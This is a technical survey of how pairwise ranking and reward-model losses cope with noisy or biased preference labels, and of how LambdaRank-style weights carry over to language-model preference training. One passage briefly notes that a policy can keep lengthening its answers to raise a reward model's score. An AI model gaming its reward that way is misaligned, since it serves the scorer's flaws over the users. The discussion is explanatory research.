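Suppose a trained scorer gives the labeled winner of a pair a score 5 lower than the loser's, so the score gap is d = −5. The scorer is fairly confident in the opposite ranking, so either its ranking or the label is wrong.

When a model scores the labeled winner 5 points below the other item (a score difference of d = −5), the gradient of the plain logistic loss has magnitude σ(5) = 0.99. The squared hinge loss with a margin of 1 has a gradient of magnitude 12 at d = −5 and 22 at d = −10, so Burges and colleagues had reason to expect the logistic loss to cope with noisy labels better than a quadratic cost. But the logistic gradient stays close to 1 as d falls further, so even a very implausible label keeps influencing training.

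*Label smoothing* replaces every hard label with a soft target, such as 0.9. This hardly changes the force at d = −5, which is 0.9 − σ(d) = 0.89 instead of 1 − σ(d) = 0.99.

Christiano and colleagues took another route when they trained reward models on video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better than the other. Half of the random answers happen to be right, so the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The probability of the recorded label becomes

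0.05 + 0.9 σ(d)

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Its pull is

σ(−d) · 0.9 σ(d) / (0.05 + 0.9 σ(d))

The first factor is the gradient magnitude of the plain logistic loss, and the rest is the probability, given the label and the current scores, that the person was not answering at random. At d = −5 that probability is only 0.11, which reduces the gradient magnitude from 0.99 to 0.11.

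| Loss | d = −5 | d = 0 | d = 2 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Soft target of 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| 10% random answers | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.006 |

The negative entry means that the soft target pulls the scores back together once the gap exceeds log 9 = 2.20. This usefully keeps a large network from becoming ever more certain of labels it has memorized, but it worsens the effect of flips, which already shrink the gap. In the earlier example, flips at ε = 0.2 reduced the gap from 2.20 to 1.05. Training on those labels with soft targets of 0.8 reduces it further, to 0.59. A loss of Christiano and colleagues' type with the flip rate set to 20% restores the full 2.20, because it treats the recorded 74% as a true 90% altered by flips.

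The loss with random answers has its own risk because somebody has to choose the rate. Christiano and colleagues adopted their adjustment after finding it helpful in early experiments, but they assumed the 10% rate rather than measuring it. If annotators never answer at random and 90% of them really prefer A, assuming a 10% rate increases the gap from 2.20 to 2.83.

### An unbiased correction

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed to correct the loss itself. Write ℓ(d) for the logistic pairwise loss log(1 + e^(−d)). If the flip rate ε is known, the corrected loss for a recorded label is

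[ (1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d) ] / (1 − 2ε)

The label is correct with probability 1 − ε and contributes this amount, or flipped with probability ε and contributes the same expression with d and −d exchanged. In the average, the ℓ(−d) terms cancel and ℓ(d) remains, so the expected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. Natarajan and colleagues had derived the same kind of correction for ordinary classifiers in 2013.

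For the logistic loss the formula simplifies, because ℓ(−d) = ℓ(d) + d:

corrected loss = ℓ(d) − d · ε/(1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing with a target of 1 − ε gives ℓ(d) + εd, so the two methods add terms of opposite sign. Smoothing keeps the scores closer together, while the correction drives them further apart to offset the shrinkage. On the contradicted pair with d = −5, the corrected loss at ε = 0.1 has a gradient of magnitude 1.12, larger than that of the plain loss, so the correction does more damage if that label is wrong. It relies on correct labels being more common and also having larger gradients than under the plain loss.

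The price is variance. A flip changes the plain loss for a pair by |d|, and it changes the corrected loss by |d|/(1 − 2ε), so the variance that flips cause is

ε(1 − ε) d² / (1 − 2ε)²

The corrected loss has 2.8 times the plain loss's variance at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for policies that are linear in fixed features, the number of comparisons enough to guarantee a given quality grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − 2ε)². The corrected loss also has no lower limit, so when each pair has just one label, a network that can memorize pairs can keep reducing the loss by widening the score gap in every pair.

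In their main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 on 10,000 comparisons to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers flipped 40% of the labels. The figures are average true rewards at the end of training.

| Method | Clean labels | Plain loss | Smoothed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
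| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss performs best in both rows, while smoothing improves the reward model but makes DPO worse. On Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, with ε set to 0.1, the corrected loss improved a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for smoothing.

The movie-review test suits the method because the noise is exactly the kind the formula assumes. Chowdhury and colleagues also left out the most interesting rival, a loss that includes the chance of a flipped label in the predicted probability. At ε = 0.05, this is the loss Christiano and colleagues had used. Chowdhury and colleagues write it down but set it aside because its expected value differs from that of the clean loss. A developer needs the right scores, though, and with enough labels this loss recovers them too.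 It also gives little weight to pairs whose labels look wrong, while the unbiased loss gives them more.

### One misjudged document, many wrong pairs

Both corrections assume that flips are independent, which is false when a program builds pairs from grades. Suppose a query has 20 documents, four at each grade from 0 to 4, and an assessor mistakenly gives one of the grade-0 documents a 4. That single mistake makes the document the winner in 15 of the query's 159 pairs. Twelve of those pairs are reversed, and the other three should have been ties.

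In *Suppressing Outliers in Pairwise Preference Ranking*, Carvalho, Elsas and colleagues (2008) trained a RankSVM, found that it gave a few of its own training pairs very negative score gaps, and retrained it without the worst ones. Removing all pairs with gaps below −15 improved results on test data, and raising the cutoff as far as −4 improved them further. Higher cutoffs discarded too much useful data and made the results worse.

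The general method of Carvalho and colleagues replaces the hinge loss, whose gradient never shrinks on a misordered pair, with an S-shaped function of the score gap that levels off, such as σ(−d). The new loss approximates a count of misordered pairs, so a badly misordered pair adds hardly more to it than a slightly misordered one. It is the pairwise objective without the logarithm, and a badly wrong scorer hardly improves when trained on it. Carvalho and colleagues therefore started from a trained ranker and used the new loss only to refine it.

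They measured mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that rewards relevant items near the top. Refining a RankSVM raised the score on all eight data sets, but most gains were below 0.01. The four statistically significant gains were in recommending email recipients and in set expansion, which means finding further members of a given set. The gains on the three document-search collections, including the largest, from 0.203 to 0.244, could be due to chance. Refining a simpler ranker, a perceptron that had made only five passes over the data, brought significant gains on every data set. Some of that improvement may come from the additional training, because they did not also refine the perceptron with an ordinary loss for comparison.

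A very negative gap is also ambiguous evidence of a wrong label. Carvalho and colleagues point out that queries usually contain two or three words, so the features may be too poor to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. In that case, the label is right, but the scorer lacks the information to rank the pair correctly. Removing the pair makes training smoother without making the data more accurate.

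*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) gave evidence that search assessors find it easier to state a preference between two results than to grade them. Direct comparisons also limit the spread of a mistake, because a wrong judgment about one pair affects only that pair. Reward-model data lose part of this protection when labelers rank many answers at once. If an InstructGPT labeler mistakenly ranked the best of nine answers last, 8 of the 36 resulting pairs would be wrong.

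### Clicks and other systematic biases

Search researchers learned most about systematic bias by studying clicks. Users tend to look at the top of a page and trust its order, so the first result gets some of its clicks because of its position. In a 2005 eye-tracking study, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top two results for some users and found that the result in first position still got more clicks.

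The rule that a clicked result beats a skipped one above it is an early answer to this problem. It uses only results that the user has probably seen, and it counts a click only when the click goes against the displayed order. But every preference it produces favors a lower-ranked result over a higher-ranked one, so a scorer could satisfy them all by reversing the list.

A later method estimates the bias and divides it out. Suppose 90% of users look at the first result and 30% at the fifth, and that those who look click if the page is relevant to them. A page relevant to 20% of users gets clicks from 18% in first position, while a page relevant to 40% gets clicks from only 12% in fifth. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who looked gives 20% and 40%, which puts the pages in the right order. Joachims and two colleagues built this weighting into RankSVM in 2017, and swapped results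 at random to estimate how often users look at each position. As with the correction for flips, the result is right on average but noisier, because a click in fifth position now counts as 3.3 clicks.

Position bias in answer comparisons is easier to handle. If an annotator picks the left answer without thinking in 10% of cases, showing the answers in random order makes half of those picks wrong on average, for a flip rate of 5%. The annotator still favors the left side, but the bias no longer favors any particular kind of answer.

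Shuffling the answers does not remove annotators' preference for longer ones. Suppose annotators overrate the longer answer in a pair by 1 point. If the shorter answer is actually better by 0.5 points, the labels will favor the longer one by 0.5 points, and collecting more labels will not correct the error. This bias is a bigger problem in RLHF than in search, because a search engine can only choose among existing pages, whereas a policy can keep lengthening its answers as long as that raises the reward model's score.

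### Disagreement and unreliable annotators

Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another in 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. A second group, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed in 77.3%. The researchers considered these rates quite high.

An agreement rate alone doesn't reveal the kind of noise. Three accounts fit 72.6% equally well:

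- Every pair has a right answer, and each labeler misses it 16.4% of the time, since 0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but people's tastes split 84 to 16 on every pair.
- On 45% of pairs everyone agrees, and on the rest the labelers are evenly split.

If labelers disagree because they misclick at random, the learned score gaps are too small and need correcting, but if they disagree because their tastes differ, the gaps are right. Asking the same labeler about the same pair twice would help distinguish these explanations, because people with firm tastes repeat their answers and people who misclick at random often don't.

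The accounts also imply different limits on a reward model's accuracy. A scorer that always picks the majority's preference would match a labeler's choice in 83.6% of cases under the first two accounts, but in only 72.6% under the third. In a separate experiment, Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of labelers they had trained on. That is almost at the limit under the third account, but more than 11 points below the limit under the first two. Accuracy fell to 69.6% for labelers outside the training group, so a small part of what the models learned was specific to that group.

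RankNet's developers proposed using the share of votes as a soft target. This works well when annotators' tastes really differ, but it gives careless and careful annotators' votes equal weight.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, dealt with unequal annotators. Their method, Crowd-BT, extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving annotator k a reliability ηₖ between 0 and 1:

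P(annotator k prefers A) = ηₖ σ(o) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(−o)

Here o is A's score minus B's. This is the flip model with a separate flip rate, 1 − ηₖ, for each annotator. The method estimates the scores and reliabilities together, using how often each annotator agrees with the ranking the others support. When A and B have equal scores, a label preferring A from an annotator with η = 0.95 gives a log-likelihood gradient of 0.45 with respect to o. The gradient is zero at η = 0.5, where the annotator is guessing. At η = 0.1 it is −0.40, because the model reverses the answers of someone who is nearly always wrong, which makes them informative. Chen, Jiao and Lin (2016), in *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing*, add that some pairs are more ambiguous than others, and study how to allocate a limited number of comparisons.

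Crowd-BT was designed to rank a fixed set of items that many people compare, but in typical reward-model data, each answer appears in a single comparison and annotators rarely judge the same pair. A model that scores answers by their content could still estimate reliability by comparing each annotator's labels with what it has learned from similar answers. A larger obstacle is that Crowd-BT treats any departure from the common ranking as unreliability. If 30% of annotators sincerely prefer short answers, they appear error-prone, and the method gives their labels less weight. Because the labels are the same whether a minority is mistaken or has different preferences, a developer has to decide beforehand which to assume.

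### Letting reward models find the wrong labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used reward models to look for wrong labels. They trained ten models on Anthropic's comparisons, each with the data in a different random order, and measured the strength of each pair's preference as the average of the ten score gaps. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on the opposite label.

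The researchers then had GPT-4 label the validation data, which they sorted by preference strength and divided into groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group near zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data, also sorted by strength. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did no better than guessing. The other tenths produced useful models, as did the two lowest once their labels were reversed.

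The results for the separate tenths don't prove mislabeling, because they would appear even if nobody had made a mistake. The weakest pairs are by construction those that contradict the general pattern in the data, so a model trained on them alone has to learn the opposite pattern. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence of mislabeling. They matched only one in six of the labels on the weak pairs, but should have matched about half if those pairs were just close calls.

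The proportion of suspicious pairs does not prove that their labels are wrong either. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If all judges side with the majority equally often, that rate implies a majority of about 75% on each pair, so about a quarter of single labels would go against the majority, through error or taste. The ten models flagged almost exactly that share. Reversing these labels turns a 75% majority into a unanimous one, and the best-fitting score gap, which was 1.10, grows without limit. Where the minority labels reflect taste, the scores used to train a policy then overstate how strongly people prefer one response.

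In the full experiments, Wang and colleagues reversed or smoothed the suspicious labels, and some versions also added a margin based on preference strength. On the original validation labels, ordinary training scored higher than these methods until about 4,500 steps and then declined. On GPT-4's labels, and on pairs where GPT-4 and the original label agreed, these methods were steadier and better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training overfits to noise, but the methods may instead have moved the models away from the human judges and toward GPT-4.

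The policies give some independent support. During PPO without a KL penalty, drift from the starting model rose suddenly and erratically late in training under the ordinary reward model, but steadily under the cleaned ones. GPT-4 also rated answers to harmful prompts clearly better when they came from policies trained with the cleaned models, though the improvement on 100 ordinary requests was smaller.

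All ten models learned from the same data, so they share its biases. If annotators usually favor long answers, the models will too, and they will flag labels where an annotator correctly chose the shorter answer. Reversing these labels removes the best evidence against the bias. Removing outlying pairs, as Carvalho and colleagues do, has the same weakness, but deleting a correct label does less harm than reversing it.

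*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the noise in five public data sets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. The estimates were 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 6.1% for UltraFeedback, 39% for Anthropic's data and 48% for SHP. The estimate for Anthropic's data is well above the quarter that Wang and colleagues' ten models flagged. Part of the difference may arise because Pan and colleagues study models that learn from a separate label on each answer. When both answers in a pair are good, one is still labelled "rejected", and a program that sees the answers one at a time may well treat that label as an error. The 48% figure is better read as a model's failure to predict the labels than as the share of people who were wrong.

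Pan and colleagues rightly criticize older methods that correct labels with a single flip rate. These methods assume that mistakes are equally likely everywhere, but hard or ambiguous prompts produce more of them. Wang and colleagues had tried such methods and found them unsuitable for the same reason, but gave no figures. Pan and colleagues' method instead compares each label with the model's predictions for texts of similar meaning, and allows a set fraction of examples that fit badly to be ignored during training. This handles noise that varies from prompt to prompt, but not a bias that all similar examples share.

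### Tests with artificial noise

Most recent studies add noise to existing data and measure how well a method performs despite it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard protocol, which swaps the winner and loser in a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs. The paper presents this as a stand-in for noisy, subjective or contradictory annotations. But uniform swaps imitate only misclicks, which don't change which item in a pair most annotators prefer.

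Reward models tolerate a good deal of label noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on graded preferences, after replacing some of the labels with random ones. The model's accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half random, and 53.2% with all random. This tolerance is unsurprising for ordinary two-way labels, because making half of them random is equivalent to flipping a quarter, which halves small gaps between the scores of two responses but reverses none.

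In *PaTaRM* (2025), by contrast, the best accuracy of a Bradley–Terry reward model fell steadily to chance as the share of flipped labels rose. The paper attributes this to the need to fit contradictory labels with a single score. That can't be the whole explanation, since contradictory labels on similar pairs average out as long as the correct ones are in the majority. At moderate flip rates, a likelier cause is that the model memorizes individual flipped labels. At a rate of one half, the labels carry no information about which response is preferred.

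*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a different kind of noise, drawing 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model itself. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless choice. Performance followed the same trend with the number of comparisons as it had without noise, though less tightly, and the researchers suspect that more comparisons would make the trend clearer. Although this error rate is higher than a 20% flip rate, the errors fall mostly on close pairs, as the logistic loss assumes, so the loss needs no correction and the gaps don't shrink.

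Tests of systematic noise are rarer. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, once with labels flipped at random and once with flips that depended on answer length. Its method gives less weight to pairs whose score gap is fragile under small changes to the model, and it held up better than the strongest rival under both kinds of noise. Length-dependent flips are the harder test because a scorer can learn the pattern and apply it to new answers.

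## Weighting pairs by their effect on the ranking

The logistic pairwise loss weights pairs unequally. Its gradient has magnitude σ(−d), where d is the better item's score minus the other's, so a pair misordered by 3 points has a gradient about twenty times as large as one ordered correctly by 3. But the gradient depends only on the two scores. For the same score gap, misordering the first two results on a page counts no more than misordering the ninth and tenth, and ranking a perfect page below a useless one counts no more than misordering two pages one grade apart. LambdaRank makes the gradient also depend on the items' positions and the difference in their grades.

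### Fewer errors and a worse first result

Burges and colleagues explain why pairs should be weighted by their effect on the ranking, using a query with two relevant documents among n results. The scorer ranks one relevant document first and the other last, below all n − 2 irrelevant ones, which gives n − 2 misordered pairs. Training then moves the relevant documents to second and third place. This leaves only two misordered pairs, but the first result is now irrelevant. With ten results, the number of misordered pairs falls from eight to two, yet NDCG drops from 0.79 to 0.69.

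A scorer has limited capacity and cannot order every pair correctly. If relevant documents are ranked second and tenth, moving the second to the top takes a smaller change in score than moving the tenth there. Burges and colleagues therefore wanted training to raise the score of a relevant document near the top much more strongly than the score of one far down.

RankNet's gradient can push a relevant document near the bottom of a list harder than one near the top. Suppose that a list of ten has relevant documents only in second and tenth place, and that neighboring scores are 1 apart. The document in tenth place trails eight irrelevant documents and gets nearly the maximum push of 1 from most of them, for a total of 7.5. The document in second place trails only one irrelevant document, and its total push is 1.2, including small pushes from the irrelevant documents below it.

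### The lambda gradient

A smooth cost function that behaves well for every possible order is hard to construct, because each document's position depends on the scores of all the others. Burges and colleagues wrote down a gradient directly instead. The program sorts a query's documents by their current scores and then applies a rule that gives the push for each pair. If document i has a higher grade than document j, the rule they chose is

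λ = σ(sⱼ − sᵢ) · |2^lᵢ − 2^lⱼ| · |1/log(1 + posᵢ) − 1/log(1 + posⱼ)| / maxDCG

where s is a score, l a grade, pos a position in the sorted list, and maxDCG the DCG of the best possible order. Document i's score goes up by this amount times the learning rate, and document j's goes down by the same amount. (The original formula omits the vertical bars, but the accompanying text gives the positive push to the more relevant document, which requires them.)

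The first factor is the gradient of RankNet's loss for the pair. The grade factor is the difference between the two documents' values in the DCG formula, and the position factor is the difference between their discounts. The product of these two differences, divided by maxDCG, is the change in NDCG if the two documents swapped places and the others stayed in place.

Suppose a scorer ranks four documents in the order A, B, C, D, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their grades are 1, 4, 0 and 2. With base-2 logarithms, maxDCG is 17.39.

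| Pair | Current order | RankNet push | Grade factor | Position factor | Lambda gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | Wrong | 0.731 | 14 | 0.369 | 0.217 |
| D over A | Wrong | 0.953 | 2 | 0.569 | 0.062 |
| D over C | Wrong | 0.731 | 3 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| B over C | Right | 0.269 | 15 | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| B over D | Right | 0.119 | 12 | 0.200 | 0.016 |
| A over C | Right | 0.119 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.003 |

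RankNet gives the largest gradient to D and A, the wrongly ordered pair with the largest score gap. LambdaRank gives the largest gradient to B and A, because swapping them would put the best document first and raise NDCG from 0.68 to 0.97. It even gives a larger gradient to B and C, which are already in the right order, than to the wrongly ordered D and C.

The totals for each document also differ. RankNet raises D, a middling document, more strongly than B, the best one (1.56 against 1.12), while LambdaRank raises B almost five times as strongly as D (0.264 against 0.055).

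LambdaRank's weights are meant to make it push relevant documents near the top of the list harder than those lower down, but large score gaps can outweigh them. In the list of ten with scores 1 apart, LambdaRank still pushes the relevant document in tenth place 3.7 times as hard as the one in second place, down from 6.3 times under RankNet. This is because exchanging the tenth result with the first would raise NDCG more than exchanging the second with the first. When all ten scores are nearly equal, LambdaRank pushes the higher relevant document 1.6 times as hard as the lower one, while RankNet pushes both equally.

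### When a cost function exists

Anyone can write down rules for pushing scores, but the rules may not be the gradient of anything. Suppose a cost C does exist, with λᵢ = −∂C/∂sᵢ. Then ∂λᵢ/∂sⱼ and ∂λⱼ/∂sᵢ are the same second derivative of C, taken in a different order, and so

∂λᵢ/∂sⱼ = ∂λⱼ/∂sᵢ for every pair of documents

The matrix of these derivatives, the Jacobian, must therefore be symmetric. Burges and colleagues use the Poincaré lemma to show that symmetry is also sufficient if it holds for all scores and the λ values vary smoothly. In their comparison with physics, the pushes are then like forces that come from a potential energy, such as those of a set of springs, so moving the documents' scores around a closed loop neither gains nor loses energy.

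They do not check their chosen rule against the condition. The rule meets it as long as the order of the documents stays the same, because the grade and position factors are then constants and the cost is a sum of logistic pairwise losses, each multiplied by its NDCG change. But when two documents swap places, the weights of their pairs with other documents jump. If A and B in the example swapped, the position factor for D and A would fall from 0.569 to 0.200. The weighted sum generally jumps too, so with three or more documents LambdaRank does not descend a single continuous cost.

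Without such a cost function, no quantity is certain to improve with every small step. Burges and colleagues instead monitored NDCG over the top ten results on the training data and lowered the learning rate whenever NDCG fell.

### Results on search data and later theory

"Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions" tested LambdaRank against RankNet on three data sets. It made RankNet a strong baseline by keeping the version with the highest NDCG on validation data and tuning the learning rate for both methods.

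| Data | Queries | Documents per query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 25,000 | 50 | LambdaRank clearly better |
| Web search | 25,000 | 26.1 on average | LambdaRank better |
| Intranet search | 400 | 59.4 on average | No significant difference |

On the web data, a linear scorer trained with LambdaRank matched a two-layer RankNet in NDCG at the larger cut-offs within the top ten, so weighting the pairs helped about as much as adding a hidden layer. On the intranet data, LambdaRank's average NDCG was higher at every cut-off for linear scorers, but the error ranges overlapped, and the results for two-layer scorers were even closer. With so few queries, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of moderate size.

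Burges and colleagues chose the rule from ten candidates based on its performance on web validation data, so LambdaRank had more chances than RankNet to fit that collection. But the test queries were separate, and LambdaRank with the same rule also outperformed RankNet on the artificial data, which they had not used to choose the rule.

Later work tried to explain why a rule without a loss function works. In 2009 Donmez, Svore and Burges examined whether LambdaRank reaches a local optimum, a point where no small change to the scorer's weights improves the ranking measure. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as evidence that the rule can optimize DCG. A local optimum may still be well short of the best attainable ranking.

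LambdaLoss, which Wang, Li and three colleagues published in 2018, treats weighted sums of pairwise losses as bounds on a ranking measure. Liu and colleagues credit it with a theoretical justification for LambdaRank and a proof of convergence. According to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, LambdaRank's weights correspond to a coarse bound on NDCG, and the framework also supplies a tighter one. Its weight for a pair k positions apart is

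|2^lᵢ − 2^lⱼ| · (1/log(1 + k) − 1/log(2 + k))

The position factor is 0.369 for neighbors, 0.131 for documents two places apart and 0.069 for those three places apart, wherever they are in the list. In the example, the weight for D and C, neighbors at the bottom, rises more than fivefold, and the weight for D and A falls by almost nine-tenths. This version of LambdaRank has a better theoretical basis but loses part of the original intuition, because two neighbors at the top have the same position factor as two at the bottom. A third version adds ten times this weight to LambdaRank's own, and Lee and colleagues describe it as the strongest of the three in search.

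### Isolated pairs of answers

Most preference data for reward models consist of separate pairs. If the preferred answer has grade 1 and the rejected one grade 0, the grade factor is 1, maxDCG is 1, and the only two positions are first and second. The change in NDCG is then

1 − 1/log₂3 = 0.369

for every pair, whichever answer currently scores higher. Multiplying every pair's gradient by 0.369 has the same effect as a lower learning rate, so LambdaRank reduces to RankNet.

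Finer grades make the weights unequal again. A pair with grades 4 and 3 gets a weight of 0.152, while one with grades 4 and 0 still gets 0.369. But these weights depend only on the grades, so they are another way to weight pairs by how strongly a labeler prefers one answer. Position can affect the weights only if the data contain lists of at least three answers.

Some preference datasets include more than two answers to each prompt. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives an order but no grades. Other developers have scores for several answers but discard most of them. About 73% of the training pairs for Skywork-Reward came from collections in which an existing reward model had scored five answers to each prompt. Liu and colleagues used the collections' own pairs, which matched the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and left out the other three.

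### Whether the top matters more for a reward

Besides a list, the developer needs a reason to care most about the top. Best-of-n sampling provides one because it returns only the highest-scoring answer, so mistakes among the others don't affect what the user sees. The matching measure is NDCG at a cut-off of one, where the position factor is 1 for pairs that include the current top answer and 0 for all others. If the four documents in the example were answers, B and A would get a push of 0.68, D and A 0.13, and A and C 0.01. The other three pairs would get none, even though they could still help the scorer learn what a good answer looks like. LambdaRank's gradual discount is a compromise that gives the top more weight but still uses the other pairs.

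Reinforcement learning gives a reason too. Under the KL penalty, the best policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so it mostly writes answers to which the reward model gives high scores. Suppose all the answers to a prompt start out equally likely, and the reward model mistakenly exchanges the scores of two of them. Their final probabilities change places as well, and the average true reward falls by

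(difference in true reward) × (difference in probability)

The lambda weight has the same form, with the DCG value in place of the reward and the position discount in place of the probability. The size of the emphasis depends on β. With three answers whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the losses are:

| Mistake | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | Position factor in NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the top two | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
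| Exchange the bottom two | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

At β = 0.5, the mistake at the top matters 7.4 times as much as the one at the bottom, compared with 2.8 times under NDCG. At β = 2, the ratio is only 1.6. Because the ratio changes with β, a fixed logarithmic discount can only by coincidence match the weighting suited to reinforcement learning.

The calculation also describes a policy that has finished training. Early in training, the policy writes many mediocre answers, and it needs correct rewards for them in order to improve. The best answer in a list from the starting model may be ordinary for the trained policy, so emphasizing the top of old lists can miss the distinctions that matter later.

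LambdaRank's weights also have the same drawback as weights based on stated preference strength. When labelers who disagree about a pair give different grades, the best-fitting score gap is no longer the log odds of the preference.

### Lambda weights in policy training

The published language-model trials apply these weights to the policy, with DPO's score for each answer in place of a reward model's.

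In LiPO, Liu and colleagues treat a prompt as a query and its answers as documents. With two answers per prompt, the logistic pairwise loss gives DPO, and RankSVM's hinge loss gives SLiC. With longer lists, their main method, LiPO-λ, multiplies each pair's logistic loss by LambdaRank's grade and position factors.

The LiPO-λ experiments used a language model with 770 million parameters to write eight answers to each prompt. A separate model with 11 billion parameters compared every pair of answers, and each answer's grade was its average probability of winning. These grades lie between 0 and 1, where 2^l is nearly linear. If the comparisons put all eight answers in a definite order, the grade factor for the top two is only 1.7 times that for the bottom two. In search, the grade factor for grades 4 and 3 is eight times that for grades 1 and 0. Most of LiPO-λ's emphasis on the top answers therefore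 comes from the position factor.

*TPO* (Liao, Chu and Wang, 2024) used the same kind of weight to train language models on mathematics. Its data had ten solutions for each of 10,795 problems, and ChatGPT graded each solution from −100 to 100 by comparing it with a correct one. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) developed an alternative to LiPO-λ and reran LiPO-λ as a baseline.

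The next table compares lambda weights with an unweighted logistic loss on several pairs per prompt. The first two rows are from LiPO, the middle two from TPO and the last two from Zhou and colleagues' reruns. For summaries and dialogue, the figures are win rates over a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Judge | Equal weights | Lambda weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, T5 (770 million parameters) | PaLM 2 | 67.1 ± 1.2% | 68.3 ± 1.1% |
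| Dialogue, T5 (770 million parameters) | PaLM 2 | 44.8 ± 1.0% | 47.9 ± 1.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2 (7 billion) | Correct answers | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeekMath (7 billion) | Correct answers | 72.7% | 73.4% |
| Dialogue, Qwen1.5 (0.5 billion) | GPT-4 | 33.9 ± 1.0% | 35.6 ± 4.3% |
| Dialogue, Qwen1.5 (1.8 billion) | GPT-4 | 56.2 ± 1.6% | 63.0 ± 2.6% |

Lambda weights do better in every row, but the error ranges overlap in two of the four rows that have them. Zhou and colleagues' result for the 1.8-billion-parameter model is valuable because they were promoting a different method, so they had no stake in LiPO-λ's success.

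Human evaluators also preferred LiPO-λ. Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare answers from LiPO-λ, DPO on all pairs, and DPO with the Plackett–Luce loss. Workers chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best in 40% of cases, against 19% and 16% for the other two. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. These results are stronger evidence than LiPO-λ's lead in the 11-billion-parameter model's grades (90.6% against 88.5% on summaries), because the researchers had also used that model to grade the training answers and select the final version of each policy.

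A further test used 2,600 prompts, each with three answers that people had ranked. LiPO-λ's win rate was 27.1%, compared with 25.5% for DPO on all pairs, but there were only 155 test prompts, so the difference is two or three answers.

The mathematics rows do not isolate the effect of the weights. For Qwen2, the unweighted loss has the same scores on all four test sets as a DPO run that Liao and colleagues report elsewhere, which paired the best solution with each of the others. If they are the same run, it used nine pairs per problem and left out the comparisons among the other nine solutions. It probably also lacked TPO's second component, which adjusts the reward of each step in a solution. Without that component TPO scored 54.0%, which leaves a lead of 0.7 points for the weights and the additional comparisons together. Going from one pair per problem to nine, without weights, made a larger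 difference, raising DPO's score from 50.9% to 53.3%.

In all these methods, every DPO score is zero at the start of training, so the sorted order is arbitrary and the first position factors depend on how the program breaks ties. The order becomes meaningful only as the scores move apart. Even then, the top answer is the one whose probability has risen most, which may not be the one the policy is most likely to write.

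### NDCG without lambda weights

Zhou and colleagues' own method, DRPO, makes NDCG smooth so that gradient descent can improve it directly. It sorts the answers by repeatedly comparing neighbors, but replaces each yes-or-no swap with a partial one. If two scores are close, each answer goes partly into both positions. DRPO then computes NDCG from the blended grades at each position, so small changes in score change the result smoothly.

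With the smaller Qwen1.5 model, DRPO's win rate was 42.8 ± 5.0%, compared with 35.6% for LiPO-λ. But DRPO also replaces DPO's score with the answer's average log probability per token plus a margin based on rank. When Zhou and colleagues kept the usual score, the win rate was 38.3 ± 3.4%, a range that overlaps with LiPO-λ's.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how fast the discount falls with position r:

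| Discount | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 1/√r | 40.5 ± 4.4% |
| 1/log(1 + r) | 42.8 ± 5.0% |
| 1/r | 43.4 ± 5.1% |
| 1/r² | 40.4 ± 4.2% |

With eight answers, the last answer gets 35% of the first answer's weight under the gentlest discount and less than 2% under the steepest, yet the results are indistinguishable. Replacing NDCG with a loss that only compares the predicted order with the correct one had a larger effect, lowering the win rate to 33.1 ± 5.3%. That loss ignores the grades as well as the discount, so the grades may account for much of NDCG's benefit.

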